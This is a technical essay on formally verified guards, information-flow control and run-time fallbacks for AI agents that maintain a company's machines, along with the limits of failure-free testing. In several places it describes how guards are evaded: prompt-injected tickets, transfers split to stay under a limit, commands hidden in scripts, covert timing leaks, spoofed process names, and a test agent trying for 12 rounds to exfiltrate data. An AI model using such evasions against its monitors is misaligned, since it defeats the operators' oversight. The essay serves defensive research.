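*Provably Secure Agent Guardrail* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives a proof with the same structure. It treats the model as a superhuman adversary that knows all the rules. The model must submit each action in a fixed format, and code with no learned component translates the request into a formula. An SMT solver, a program that determines whether a set of logical and arithmetical conditions can all be true together, then checks the formula against the current state and the safety rules. If they contradict each other, the action does not run.

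In one demonstration, the agent may transfer at most 500 in total and lacks the privilege level needed to change that limit. An attacker might split a larger payment into six transfers of 100. A guard that checks each request separately would approve all six, but Wu and colleagues' guard keeps a running total and refuses the sixth. It made no mistakes with five different models playing the attacker, while a language model acting as judge got between 43% and 100% of cases right. The guard's solver took 0.44 milliseconds per decision and the judge about 15 seconds. Wu and colleagues present these cases as illustrations of the mechanism, which is fair because the assurance comes from their theorem and a handful of scenarios could not provide it.

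The theorem depends on an assumption called "structured intent fidelity". Read literally, this means that the structured request faithfully expresses what the agent intends, and the paper acknowledges that translating open-ended language into formal requests is an unsolved problem. The deletion claim does not need this assumption, because what the model meant makes no difference if the guard checks the same parameters that the system then executes. Intent does matter for the company's third claim, that the agent only takes actions its operator would approve, because the request has to match what somebody wanted.

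The deletion claim also depends on a second use of the assumption. At the step where the solver permits an action, Wu and colleagues use the assumption to conclude that the real execution matches the formula and has no side effects that the formula omits. Links, installers and scheduled jobs are such side effects, so the proof assumes that much of the hard engineering has already been done.

The solver permits an action if it is possible for the rules to hold alongside it, but safety requires them to hold in every possible outcome. These tests give the same result when the request and the state fix every relevant value, as they do in the transfer example. But if the formula leaves open where a link points, the solver can pick a target inside "scratch", find no contradiction, and permit the deletion, even though the link may point elsewhere. It would be sounder to check whether any outcome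 of the action could break a rule, and permit the action only if none could.

Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the guard proves only "the absence of violations against explicitly defined axioms", and that an agent can exploit the gap left by any rule the guard's designers forgot. They recommend the method for a short list of non-negotiable prohibitions and think it less suited to broad business rules, which seems right.

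### The kernel under the guard

The guard runs on an operating system. If a flaw in that system lets the agent's process overwrite the guard's memory, the proof may no longer apply to the code that is running. The best-known answer to this problem is seL4, a microkernel, which is a kernel reduced to a few basic mechanisms. File systems and most drivers run above it as ordinary programs. seL4 controls access through capabilities.

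*The Proof*, by Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind seL4, gives the theorem that the kernel's binary code does what its abstract specification describes "and nothing more". It also warns that a proof establishes exactly what somebody stated, which may differ from what they meant. *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*, by Klein, Andronick and colleagues, describes the chain of proofs. One shows that the C code meets the specification, another that the binary matches the C code, and others that the kernel enforces access control and restricts the flow of information. Together they rule out whole categories of attack. For example, a process without a capability for the guard's memory cannot write to that memory, whatever sequence of system calls it tries.

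seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists the developers' assumptions. They assume that about 340 lines of hand-written assembly code in the ARM version, about 1,200 lines that start the kernel, and the hardware, including its caches, all work correctly. They also assume that no device misuses direct memory access, which lets a disk or network card write to memory without going through the processor. Drivers for such devices need their own proofs. An agent that installs updates could break this assumption by installing a new network driver. The confidentiality proof also does not cover timing channels, in which one program infers another's secrets from how long operations take.

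A list like this is a strength because an auditor can check a page of assumptions, whereas nobody can check every line of a conventional kernel. But the proof took a lot of work. Trustworthy Systems counts 8,700 lines of C code in the kernel and 200,000 lines of proof, which people wrote by hand and a computer checked. The whole project, including design and implementation, took about 25 person-years. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) puts the verification alone at 20 person-years.

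seL4 would not give the company its deletion claim by itself. The kernel has no notion of a file, so the company would also have to verify the file system that runs above it. And most guards for agents run on Linux, which has tens of millions of lines of code. The security argument in *AgentKernel*, for example, assumes that the host kernel enforces the rules it receives.

### Proofs written by AI

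Proofs now take much less work to produce than they used to. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, explained that language models suit this work despite their errors because a proof assistant checks every step mechanically. The checker rejects invalid proofs, so the model can keep trying until it produces a valid one. The checker is small, and it is the only part of the process that anyone has to trust.

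In October 2026 Anthropic and the company Theorem announced that the model Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, after patching bugs in some of them. The libraries come from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests widely used software with random inputs. Smith (2026), in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source*, puts the proofs at 180 million lines, about 900 times the length of seL4's. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, puts them at a billion lines. Nobody will read proofs of either length, so trust in the results depends on the proof checker and on what the theorems state.

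EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes proofs that 239 test programs built from the libraries exit normally on any input under 64 megabytes, with no crash, memory error or failed assertion. The proofs cover the programs as they run in a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor and of Linux. They give far more assurance than testing could, since no test suite covers all inputs of that size. Ruling out memory errors also matters for security because they are a common way into a system. But a program can avoid crashing and still do the wrong thing, as a guard that permitted every request would.

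A week later, *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) reported a machine-checked proof covering the behaviour of a complete Linux program on x86, the processor family in most PCs and servers. Frontier models working under expert guidance produced this proof too. A proof about the binary removes the compiler from the trusted computing base, so compiler bugs cannot invalidate it.

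A guard that checks deletions might be a few hundred lines long, much smaller than many of these libraries. The effort of proving it correct is probably no longer a good reason to leave it unverified. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) argues that the difficulty is now in stating the right theorem. In one case it discusses, Boris Cherny, who leads the coding agent Claude Code at Anthropic, asked a model to formalise the Claude Agent SDK, a toolkit for building harnesses, and got 16 sets of fixes for bugs and timing errors. The paper calls this an excellent way to find bugs, but points out that it does not yet show that the code is correct, because a proof covers only its own formal model and specification.

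Some work that looks like verification produces no proof. *FM-Agent* (Ding, Wang and Chen, 2026) uses a language model to reason about large programs in the style of Hoare logic, which gives each function a condition that must hold before it runs and another that must hold after. In FM-Agent the conditions are written in ordinary English, and a language model judges whether the code satisfies them. FM-Agent bases each function's specification on how other code uses the function, so that a bug in the function does not end up in the specification. For example, one C compiler failed to recognise the keyword "nullptr". A specification based on the faulty code accepted this, but one based on the calling code exposed the mistake.

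In about two days, the tool checked four AI-written systems totaling 277,000 lines of code and found 522 new bugs, 23 of them in an operating-system kernel. It confirmed each bug by running a test that triggered it. The tool is very good at finding bugs, but when it finds none, that is little evidence that the code has none. In a preliminary experiment, a model correctly predicted the results of small functions in 438 of 444 cases. If every step in a chain of reasoning were that reliable and errors were independent, a 100-step chain would be entirely correct only about a quarter of the time. Ding and colleagues say the tool "cannot ensure soundness".

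### Why secrets are harder to guard than files

The induction above works for any claim of the form "nothing bad happens". *Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) shows that a monitor that watches a single run of a program, and stops it when necessary, can enforce only safety properties. A property is a safety property if every violation happens at a definite point in the run and nothing that follows can undo it. "No deletion outside scratch" is a safety property because it is violated at the first forbidden deletion. Such a monitor can't enforce "every ticket eventually gets an answer", because however long a ticket has waited, an answer might still come.

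Monitoring fails to guarantee confidentiality for a different reason. Suppose the agent has read whether the company is about to be sold. It tells a supplier that maintenance will be on Tuesday if a sale is coming, and on Wednesday if not. A monitor sees an ordinary message about Tuesday. The leak shows only when someone compares this run with the one that would have happened if the secret had been different. One standard definition of confidentiality therefore requires that outsiders see the same thing in any two runs that differ only in their secrets, which a monitor that watches one run cannot check.

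seL4's developers could prove a property of this kind because they had the kernel's whole code and could reason about all its runs at once. Nobody can do so for a language model. What a guard can do is enforce a stricter rule that is a safety property. It marks data as confidential, assumes that anything the model has read may turn up in anything the model writes, and blocks the output on that basis. The supplier then gets no message about maintenance at all, harmless or otherwise, and this is where the loss of usefulness comes from.

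In Wu and colleagues' second demonstration, an agent tried for 12 rounds to move data from an internal network to the internet. It was allowed to read the confidential database, but doing so permanently marked the session, and no marked session could switch to the public network. The agent tried other routes, then called its position a "catch-22" and gave up.

A monitor also has to be able to stop the event it monitors. A kernel can refuse to open a file, but it can only observe that a process has exited. *Enforcement of In-Kernel Stateful Security Policies via eBPF* (2026) builds this distinction into its policy language, which rejects any policy that the kernel cannot enforce. For each accepted policy, the tool generates a monitor and a proof that it matches the policy's meaning. The tool then compiles the monitor to run inside Linux through eBPF, which loads small, pre-checked programs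 into the kernel.

### CaMeL: fix the plan before reading the data

Two designs from 2025 track data in finer detail than marking a whole session does, so an agent can do more before the guard has to stop it.

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) presented CaMeL, which separates planning from reading. Suppose the operator asks the agent to send a customer the log file mentioned in the customer's ticket.

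1. A first model sees only the operator's request. It writes a short program: read the ticket, extract the file name, fetch the file, send it to the customer.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It attaches to every value a record of where the value came from and who may read it. CaMeL calls these records capabilities.
3. When the program needs something from the ticket's text, a second model reads the ticket and returns the file name. This model has no tools, so an instruction hidden in the ticket has nothing to act on.
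4. Before each tool call, the interpreter compares the records on the arguments with a security policy, and either allows the call, refuses it or asks the user.

A malicious ticket cannot add a step to the program, because the first model finished writing it before anyone opened the ticket. But the ticket can still name the wrong file, such as one that holds passwords. The interpreter catches this at the last step, because the customer is not permitted to read that file. So CaMeL needs both the fixed program and the policy, and somebody has to write the policy.

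AgentDojo is a benchmark of 97 tasks in areas such as email, banking and travel, with attacks planted in the data that the agent reads. CaMeL solved 77% of the tasks with its guarantees in place, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, which is a small loss for guarantees this strong. An earlier version of the paper put CaMeL's score at 67%.

The maintenance agent would probably lose more capability under CaMeL, which works when the trusted request determines the plan. The operator's standing request is "deal with the tickets", and the work needed depends on the contents of each ticket. A planner that has not read the ticket cannot write the program. The company could prepare a few fixed programs, such as one for full disks and one for failed updates, and let the second model choose among them. An attacker could then influence the choice but not create a new program.

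Foerster, Mullins and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* when they extended the idea to agents that operate a computer through its screen. Their planner must write a complete plan, with all its branches, before it sees any screen. The resulting agents kept up to 57% of the performance of frontier models. An attacker can still alter the screen to make the agent take a branch that is in the plan but that the user did not want, which the researchers call branch steering.

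CaMeL also illustrates Schneider's point about comparing runs. If a program contains "if the company is being sold, fetch this public web page", the web address holds no secret, but whoever runs the website learns from the visit that the company is being sold. CaMeL's stricter mode handles this by treating everything inside the "if" as dependent on the condition. That mode blocks more legitimate work, and timing can still leak information.

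### FIDES: label everything and hide what is risky

Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, designed FIDES for agents that plan as they go. FIDES labels each piece of data by whether its source is trustworthy and by who may read it. When the model reads something, its context takes on those labels, so one untrusted ticket makes the whole context untrusted. A policy then sets conditions for using each tool. It might allow a consequential action only in a trusted context, and an outgoing message only if every recipient may read everything in the context.

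On its own, this would stop the maintenance agent at the first ticket. FIDES puts risky tool results into variables and shows the planning model only the variable's name. The planner can pass the variable to a tool without reading the contents. If it needs to know something about them, a separate model without tools reads the text and replies in a restricted format, such as yes or no, which makes it very hard for an attacker to pass an instruction through. Costa and colleagues found in tests on AgentDojo that the agent could complete a broad range of tasks with guarantees in place.

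Choosing how finely to label data involves a trade-off between usability and reliability. If a session contains a user's preference, a private email and an extract from a website, and everything takes the most restrictive label, the preference becomes both secret and untrusted, and the agent can hardly use it. *AgentKernel* proposes labelling each remembered item according to the sources that support it. This keeps the memory usable, but the label is right only if the system correctly works out which source an item came from, which coarse labels don't require. *AgentKernel* acknowledges that an attacker can write text that blurs the boundary between sources.

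A larger weakness of FIDES and CaMeL for an agent with operating-system powers is that both work at the level of tool calls. They check what goes into a tool and label what comes out, but they rely on the tool doing what its description says, and a shell is a tool that can do almost anything.

Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ActPlane*, compared their own system with FIDES and two other tool-level guards. ActPlane attaches labels to processes, files and network connections inside the Linux kernel, so a process that reads a password file passes the file's label to everything it starts or writes. They took 38 rules from real software projects and generated 190 examples of agents at work, 114 of which broke a rule. In some, the agent issued the forbidden command directly. In others, it wrote a script that did so or hid the command behind a harmless-looking file. ActPlane detected 77% of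 the violations, while the tool-level guards detected between 34% and 40%, and almost none of the hidden commands.

The comparison is a bit unfair to FIDES, because many of the rules, such as "run the tests before committing", were of a kind it was not designed to enforce. But a hidden command is how a deletion would get past a guard on the "delete" tool. The two levels complement each other, because the kernel can track every process but can't identify which sentence in the model's context came from the ticket, while a tool-level guard can. Kernel tracking also adds little overhead, with a slowdown of 2 to 8% in Zheng and colleagues' tests.

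### From a sentence to a rule

All these guards enforce rules that a machine can evaluate, but people state what they want in ordinary language. Zheng and colleagues examined this gap in the instruction files that developers write for coding agents in 64 popular projects. They found 1,361 statements that require or forbid something. A computer could in principle observe compliance with 83% of these, but only about a quarter of the observable ones contained everything needed to write a rule. The rest used phrases like "the full test suite" or "without approval", which only someone who knows the project or the current task can interpret. Among rules that depend on the order of events or the movement of data, 95% needed such context.

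Zheng and colleagues use a language model for the translation. It turned all 607 policies that the kernel could enforce into rules that compiled, at about three cents each. A rule that compiles can still misstate the policy. Two models cross-checked the rules, and people reviewed 100 of them. In the test with 190 examples, overly broad rules caused 17 of the 18 times ActPlane wrongly interfered. Many of the missed violations came from rules that were too narrow. After one round of corrections, the system caught 26 of the 28 violations that had remained unresolved.

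In a separate test on 361 office tasks that invite unsafe behaviour, a model wrote the rules from the task description before the agent started. An unprotected agent did something unsafe in 106 of the tasks, and ActPlane prevented 78 of these cases. In the other 28, the harm was in the wording of a message or the content of a file, or the agent reached its goal through a service whose internal operations were not visible to the kernel. ActPlane also intervened in 16% of the tasks that had been safe without it.

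Zheng and colleagues count the kernel engine and these initial rules as the trusted computing base. The engine is deterministic, and the agent cannot change the rules. But if a model wrote the rules and nobody reviewed them, the security claim depends on that model having written the right rules for the task. Relying on that model is still better than trusting the agent, because it never reads the attacker's ticket, and a person can review each rule once but could not review a million actions a day. For the deletion claim, the company needs perhaps a dozen rules and should have a person check every one.

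### Harm within the rules, and models inside the guard

Even if the company gets all this right, the agent can still delete last month's logs from "scratch" on the day before the auditors ask for them, and every guard in this section would permit it. *AgentKernel* explicitly excludes such cases, classing a poor decision that complies with policy as a reliability problem rather than a security problem. That is a reasonable way to define a theorem, but the company still loses its logs, which is especially worrying if an attacker's ticket prompted the deletion.

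Narrower permissions reduce this kind of harm. *AgentKernel* requires a new agent's permissions to be a subset of those of the agent that created it, and the kernel checks this before issuing the new agent's credentials. Authority therefore cannot grow along a chain of delegation, even if an operator sets a careless policy partway along it. Limits on quantity also help. "The agent deletes at most ten gigabytes a day across all machines" is a safety property that a guard can enforce by keeping a running total, as Wu and colleagues' guard does with money. This limit would not protect the audit logs on one machine, but it would stop an attacker from emptying 10,000 machines in an afternoon.

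A system can try to prevent the remaining harm by having another language model judge whether an action fits the user's goal. *AgentKernel* includes two such classifiers, one that screens incoming text and one that reviews doubtful actions. The paper describes this as a weakness, because the classifiers are inside the trusted computing base and nobody has yet measured how well they withstand attack in this role. It also describes the whole trusted base as large, and none of its security arguments have been checked by machine yet.

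How much damage a classifier can do depends on what its answer can change. If it can only refuse actions that the fixed rules would have allowed, the deletion claim can be proved by induction without relying on the classifier, so the claim holds even when the classifier is fooled. If it can approve an action that the rules would otherwise have blocked, every claim that depends on those rules also depends on a model. In *AgentKernel*, the classifier helps to determine which files and connections a tool may use, but only within a fixed outer limit on the agent's permissions. A company could therefore still prove that the agent never exceeds that limit. The proof would not cover whether a particular action within the limit was a good idea, which would depend on the classifier.

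## Run-time checks that fall back to a conventional policy

A guard that blocks a deletion leaves the machine as it was, but for some decisions, blocking an action is not enough. A processor has to run one process or another, and an aircraft keeps moving after its computer rejects a steering command. For these decisions, engineers pair a component they cannot verify with a fallback, a simple conventional policy that takes over when the component breaks a stated limit. Control engineers have built such systems for decades, and operating-systems researchers are now adapting the idea to learned policies in the kernel.

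### The Simplex architecture

In run-time assurance, a monitor watches an unverified controller and overrides its commands when necessary. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) introduces the method with an incident from May 2016, when a student pilot passed out while turning an F-16 over Arizona. The aircraft dived from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. A recently installed system detected that the aircraft was about to hit the ground, levelled the wings and pulled up. The system did not depend on why the pilot had stopped flying, and it would work the same way if a neural network were flying the aircraft.

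The best-known design of this kind is the Simplex architecture of the computer scientist Lui Sha. Crenshaw (2008) describes it as a way to combine two algorithms so that a system keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other. *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) uses sorting as its introductory example. An engineer has a slow sorting program that has been proved correct and a fast one that nobody can verify. The system runs the fast program, allows it only to rearrange the items, and checks that the result is in order. If the check fails or time runs out, the slow program sorts the items instead. The output is always correct, even if a person does the sorting in place of the fast program.

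Often nobody can tell whether a steering command is correct, although it is easy to check whether a list is in order. Sha's rule is to execute such a command if the simple controller could still handle the resulting state, and to reject it if it might lead to instability. The Boeing 777 works on this principle. Its main flight software is complex, and its secondary controller uses control laws from the older 747. The main software is supposed to keep the aircraft within the range of conditions that the secondary controller can handle.

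That range is the recoverable region, and it is smaller than the set of states in which nothing has gone wrong yet. A car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour has not crashed, as Hobbs and colleagues point out, but no controller can save it. Suppose a car can brake or accelerate at 5 metres per second squared. At speed *v* it needs *v*²/10 metres to stop, so a state is recoverable if the wall is at least that far away. An engineer then has to prove three things:

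1. From any recoverable state, the simple controller keeps the system in recoverable states. Full braking does this, because the stopping distance shrinks exactly as fast as the distance to the wall.
2. The switch hands over early enough that no command can take the system out of the region before the next check.
3. The switch and the simple controller always run on time, and the unverified controller cannot corrupt them.

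The second point requires a margin. Say the switch checks every tenth of a second, and the car is 44 metres from the wall at 20 metres per second. It needs 40 metres to stop, so its state is recoverable. But if the unverified controller accelerates until the next check, the car will have 41.975 metres left and need 42.025 to stop, so it will hit the wall. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) describes a common method, which is to shrink the region by an amount based on the greatest rate of change and the time between checks.

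Given these three proofs, the same induction used for a guard shows that the system stays safe. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (2021) proves a theorem of this form that holds whatever the unverified controller outputs. The paper notes that safety alone is trivial to achieve, since a switch can reject every command. It therefore also requires transparency, meaning that a controller that issues only recoverable commands stays in charge.

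The proof is about a model of the car. If ice makes the real stopping distance longer than the model assumes, the guarantee no longer holds. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) warns that the guarantee also ends if an operating system fault crashes the switch or the simple controller. Sha's group planned to put the simple controller on a separate chip for this reason. In practice, how well engineers can characterise the safe region often limits the switching rules they can derive, according to *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026).

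### Guardrails for learned kernel policies

The LDOS project has brought a looser version of this idea into the kernel. *How I learned to stop worrying and love learned OS policies* (Saxena, Chen and colleagues, 2025) proposes "guardrails" that a kernel developer writes in a short declarative language. Each guardrail has a rule, a trigger and at least one action. The rule might be that no ready task waits more than 100 milliseconds for the processor. The trigger determines when to check the rule, either at fixed intervals or whenever the kernel calls a particular function. Rules often need running totals or averages from several parts of the kernel, so the design includes a shared store that any part can write to.

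Rules can cover a policy's inputs (do they still resemble the training data?), its outputs (is it trying to allocate memory that does not exist?) or the behaviour of the system, such as whether a learned cache does better than discarding items at random. There are four corrective actions:

- **Report:** log what happened for later analysis.
- **Replace:** switch to a known safe policy.
- **Retrain:** train the model again on newer data.
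- **Deprioritise:** slow down or kill other tasks to free resources.

Only replacement is a fallback in the Simplex sense. Saxena and colleagues plan to compile each guardrail automatically into a monitor inside the kernel, as an eBPF program or a kernel module, but they list seamless compilation as an open problem in their talk slides.

The worked example is LinnOS, a learned model that predicts whether a request to a solid-state disk will be slow. If it predicts a slow response, the system withdraws the request and sends it to another disk with a copy of the data. When the model wrongly predicts a fast response, the request gets stuck at a slow disk. The guardrail checks once a second whether this happens in more than 5% of cases and, if it does, turns the model off. In the experiment, after the guardrail turned the model off, average delays were lower than with LinnOS running unguarded.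 This result, from one graph for one guardrail, shows that the mechanism can work but not how often it would turn off a useful model.

Unlike Simplex, this guardrail acts only after the limit has been broken. Nobody has proved that the system can still recover at that point. This hardly matters for LinnOS, where a second of poor performance only delays some requests, but the same design would be useless for keeping a car from hitting a wall.

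Guardrails can also interfere with one another. Saxena and colleagues warn that correcting one violation may cause another, making the system swing back and forth. Hand-written policies already have a milder form of this problem. The ACM SIGOPS article on LDOS describes a Linux feature that merges identical memory pages without regard to where another policy wants them, which can leave the merged page far from the processor that needs it. The LDOS team is also trying to reduce the need for corrections by training policies with feedback from formal verifiers, so far for network congestion control and microservice management.

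Dubeyko (2026), an IBM engineer, proposes a more gradual fallback in *Machine Learning (ML) library in Linux kernel*. The model runs as an ordinary process, partly because kernel code cannot directly use floating-point arithmetic, and sends recommendations to the kernel. The kernel tries them on some operations, then on half, and relies on them fully only if they beat the hand-written algorithm. If the recommendations get worse, the model goes back to learning. The kernel ignores them if they are very poor or if the system is under very heavy load. So far the design is a proof of concept to test the interface.

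### Schedulers that a model writes in advance

A language model is far too slow to pick the next process thousands of times a second, but it can write a program that does. The kernel then runs ordinary code, which people can read and test beforehand.

On Linux, such code can run through sched_ext, a feature that lets an administrator load a new scheduler as a set of eBPF programs while the machine is running. The kernel's eBPF verifier first rejects any program that might access memory it should not or run forever. If the loaded scheduler later causes an error or stalls a runnable task, the kernel removes it and returns every task to the default scheduler, according to the Linux kernel documentation's *Extensible Scheduler Class*. An administrator can force the same switch from the keyboard.

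In *Towards Agentic OS*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) first asked the coding agent Claude Code to write a basic scheduler from scratch. One of three attempts worked. It took 33 minutes and cost $6, whereas an expert would need about five minutes. Another produced only pseudo-code, and the third produced a tool for observing schedulers. The agent also had full administrative rights and could crash the machine.

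Their system, SchedCP, takes those rights away. A generated scheduler has to pass the eBPF verifier, then an analysis for starvation and unfairness, which the verifier does not cover, and then tests in a small virtual machine. If it passes, SchedCP issues a signed token for a limited trial, and a circuit breaker restores the old scheduler if performance drops. Generation time fell to 2.5 minutes per workload, and the cost fell to $0.45. In the headline result, the Linux kernel compiled 1.79 times faster, but this came from choosing and tuning schedulers that people had written. A scheduler that the model wrote cut average delays for batch jobs by 20%.

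*MorphSched* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) has since gone much further with generated code. The model's schedulers beat the Linux default in all 120 tested combinations of machine, main program and competing program. The average improvement was 26.5% on the measure that mattered for the main program, usually the delay that only the slowest 1% of requests exceed.

MorphSched's records also show how much the eBPF verifier misses. In a selection of cases, 12 of the model's 69 attempts failed to compile or pass the verifier, and another 33 got through but missed their performance targets. A scheduler can also speed up the main program by starving everything else, so MorphSched accepts a candidate only if the competing program keeps a set share of its normal speed. Under that rule, one scheduler for the database Redis cut its slowest delays by 22.8% while the competing program kept 89.2%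 of its speed.

MorphSched says that these checks "are not a formal correctness proof". They test performance, with no attacker involved. The Redis scheduler recognises Redis by its process name, but a Linux program can choose its own name. A hostile program could presumably call itself "redis-server" and get the same priority.

*An Agentic OS Kernel for Flexible and Enhanced Semantics* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach from scheduling to system calls. A program submits a request in plain language, and a model combines small kernel operations into a plan to carry it out. Producing a plan can take tens of seconds, so the kernel stores it for reuse. Each operation checks its own arguments and permissions, which is meant to keep the kernel safe even when the plan is wrong. These checks don't necessarily protect the user. For example, one of the tested uses is deleting many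 files at once, and a plan can delete the wrong files even if every operation passes its checks.

### Where the method transfers

Scheduling and caching suit this method well. Waiting times and cache hits are easy to measure, a conventional policy is always available, and a mistake usually just causes a delay. The fallback still needs to be checked in the setting where it will run. On the LDOS team's robot, navigation failed because the ordinary scheduler missed its deadlines, so returning to that scheduler could bring back the failure the learned policy was meant to prevent. Simplex requires a verified fallback, and a policy isn't verified just because it is the Linux default.

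The maintenance agent's other decisions are harder, partly because software has no inertia. The margin in the car example works because a car can travel only about two metres in a tenth of a second. An agent with a shell can delete everything in a single command, so there may be no intermediate state in which a monitor could detect the danger and still prevent it. A rate limit, such as the cap of ten gigabytes of deletions a day, slows the agent so that a monitor that checks every hour has time to act.

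A rate limit only reduces how much confidential data leaks. Once a customer list has reached an outsider, the system cannot return to a safe state, because nothing done on the company's machines can undo the disclosure. There is also no warning, since a single outgoing message takes the system from safe to compromised. The switch would therefore have to recognise the confidential message before it is sent, which is the job of a permit-or-deny guard, and a backup controller adds nothing to that.

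Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, identify a similar limit using the theory of dependable systems. A system can tolerate a fault only if its requirements are precise enough to recognise that something has gone wrong. If it cannot tolerate the fault, it may still fail safely, as when a faulty train stops, or recover afterwards with some loss. They note that recovering afterwards does not directly apply where the harm is irreversible.

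Refusing to act is the obvious fallback for a message, and often a good one. It works for the train because a stationary train is usually safe. But if the agent refuses to delete anything when a disk is full, the database on that disk may stop. If it refuses a security update, the vulnerability stays unpatched, and if it refuses to issue a credential during an outage, the engineer who could fix the fault cannot log in. Before relying on refusal, the company has to work out what would happen if the agent refused that type of request all day.

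It also has to assume that somebody will try to cause those refusals, possibly at the worst moment. Saxena and colleagues mention malicious processes that deliberately trigger retraining. On the company's machines, an attacker could send tickets that trip the monitor everywhere, so that the agent is off on the day a critical update comes out. The fallback may even help the attacker. Suppose that when the agent is off, a simple rule deletes the oldest logs whenever a disk fills up. An intruder who wants to erase the record of a break-in can trip the monitor and then fill the disk.

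Hobbs and colleagues distinguish systems that stay on the backup until some release condition is met from those that switch back as soon as the state is safe. An attacker can keep the first kind on its backup or make the second kind switch back and forth. A Simplex proof covers safety under any pattern of switching, so a claim such as "no deletions outside scratch" can still hold under these attacks if the fallback also obeys it. The proof does not guarantee that the agent will be available when the company needs it.

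### Making actions reversible

The best reply to these objections is that the company can change the actions so that they can be undone. For example, a deletion is irreversible only if no other copy exists. Snapshots, staged rollouts, delays and expiry dates can all give the company time to recover, although they help with some actions much more than others.

| Action | What allows recovery | What stays irreversible |
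|---|---|---|
| Delete or overwrite a file | A snapshot that the agent cannot delete | Changes since the last snapshot, and any loss that nobody notices before it expires |
| Install an update | A trial on a few machines, and a saved copy of the old system | Anything the update sent out before the company removed it |
| Issue a credential | A short lifetime and a way to revoke it | Whatever its holder read in the meantime |
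| Send data outside the company | A delay before the message leaves | Everything, once it has left |

Run-time checks help most with deletion. With snapshots, the company can define a recoverable region much like the car's, in which every file the agent has deleted in the past 30 days still exists in a snapshot. The guard keeps the system in that region by blocking any deletion that no snapshot covers, and the fallback is to restore the files. This works only if people notice a loss within 30 days, so the audit logs could be restored if the auditors came the next day but not if they came the next year. The company also needs to store the snapshots elsewhere, because the agent is deleting files to free disk space and a snapshot on the same disk would keep that space occupied.

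For updates, the company could start with 10 of its 10,000 machines and wait a day. This would catch an update that causes immediate failures and limit the damage to 0.1% of the machines, but it would miss malicious code that activates after two days. Waiting also leaves the other 9,990 machines without the update, so an urgent security fix needs a shorter trial.

Delaying a message before it is sent helps only if a person or program checks it during the delay. Human approval also helps only if the person checks carefully, and it lets them decide before an irreversible action without making the action reversible. If 1% of the agent's million daily actions were outgoing messages, people would have to review 10,000 a day. At one minute each, that is full-time work for about 21 people, who would approve almost everything and would probably soon stop reading closely.

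The company could require approval only for messages with attachments or free text, and let messages with fixed wording, such as "your ticket is closed", go out immediately. The agent's choice of when to send a fixed message can still reveal something, but the message cannot contain a customer list.

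## How much failure-free testing can show

Nobody can prove that the maintenance agent makes good decisions within its rules, but the company can run it on many tickets and count its mistakes. This testing does not require understanding how the model works, and it also covers harm that no guard blocks, such as deleting the wrong logs from "scratch". The best possible result is a long test with no mistakes, and simple arithmetic shows how low a failure rate that result supports.

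### The basic bound

Suppose each action is wrong with probability *p*, independently of the others. The probability that *n* actions in a row are all correct is (1 − *p*)^*n*, which is very close to e^(−*np*) when *p* is small. If *p* equals 3/*n*, this is e^(−3), or about 5%. An agent with a failure rate of 3/*n* or worse would therefore get through *n* tests without a failure at most one time in 20. Statisticians call this 95% confidence that the rate is below 3/*n*. To claim a rate below *p*, the company needs about 3/*p* tests without a failure for 95% confidence, or about 4.6/*p* for 99%.

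The agent takes 365 million actions a year. To average less than one wrong action a year, its failure rate must be below about 2.7 in a billion. Supporting that claim takes about 1.1 billion failure-free tests.

| Claim: fewer wrong actions than | Failure rate below | Failure-free tests needed | Equivalent work by all 10,000 machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 a day | 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 7 hours |
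| 1 a day | 1 in a million | 3 million | 3 days |
| 1 a month | 1 in 30 million | 90 million | 3 months |
| 1 a year | 1 in 365 million | 1.1 billion | 3 years |

If a single wrong action occurs during testing, the number of tests required in the last row rises to about 1.7 billion. An agent that only just met the target would fail the original test 95% of the time. To have a 90% chance of passing, its rate of wrong actions would have to be nearly 30 times lower than the claimed rate.

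### The classical argument

Two NASA engineers, Butler and Finelli, applied this reasoning to flight software in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* (1991). They considered a system that is allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. The expected wait for a single failure is over 1.1 million years with one copy on test, and 114 years with 10,000 copies.

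Fixing bugs found during testing does not help enough. The fuller 1993 version, *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, uses data from a program that failed on 98% of inputs after its first fix and on less than 0.1% after its sixth. If that trend continued, the program would need 23 fixes to reach the target. Finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years, because the remaining bugs would so rarely cause a failure.

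The aviation target comes from a rule that no catastrophic failure should be expected in the combined operational life of all aircraft of one type. Bloomfield and Rushby estimate that life at up to a billion flights of about 90 minutes each, which gives a limit of roughly one failure in a billion hours. One aircraft would take about 115,000 years to complete a billion hours of testing.

Littlewood and Strigini showed in 1993 that a system that has run for *t* hours without failing has only a 50:50 chance of surviving another *t* hours (restated in Littlewood 2000, *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*). The result assumes that every failure rate λ is equally plausible before the test. For a given λ, the chance of surviving *t* hours is e^(−λ*t*), and integrating over all λ gives 1/*t*. For 2*t* hours the integral is 1/(2*t*), which is half as much. By this reasoning, a year without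 a harmful action gives the company even odds of a second such year.

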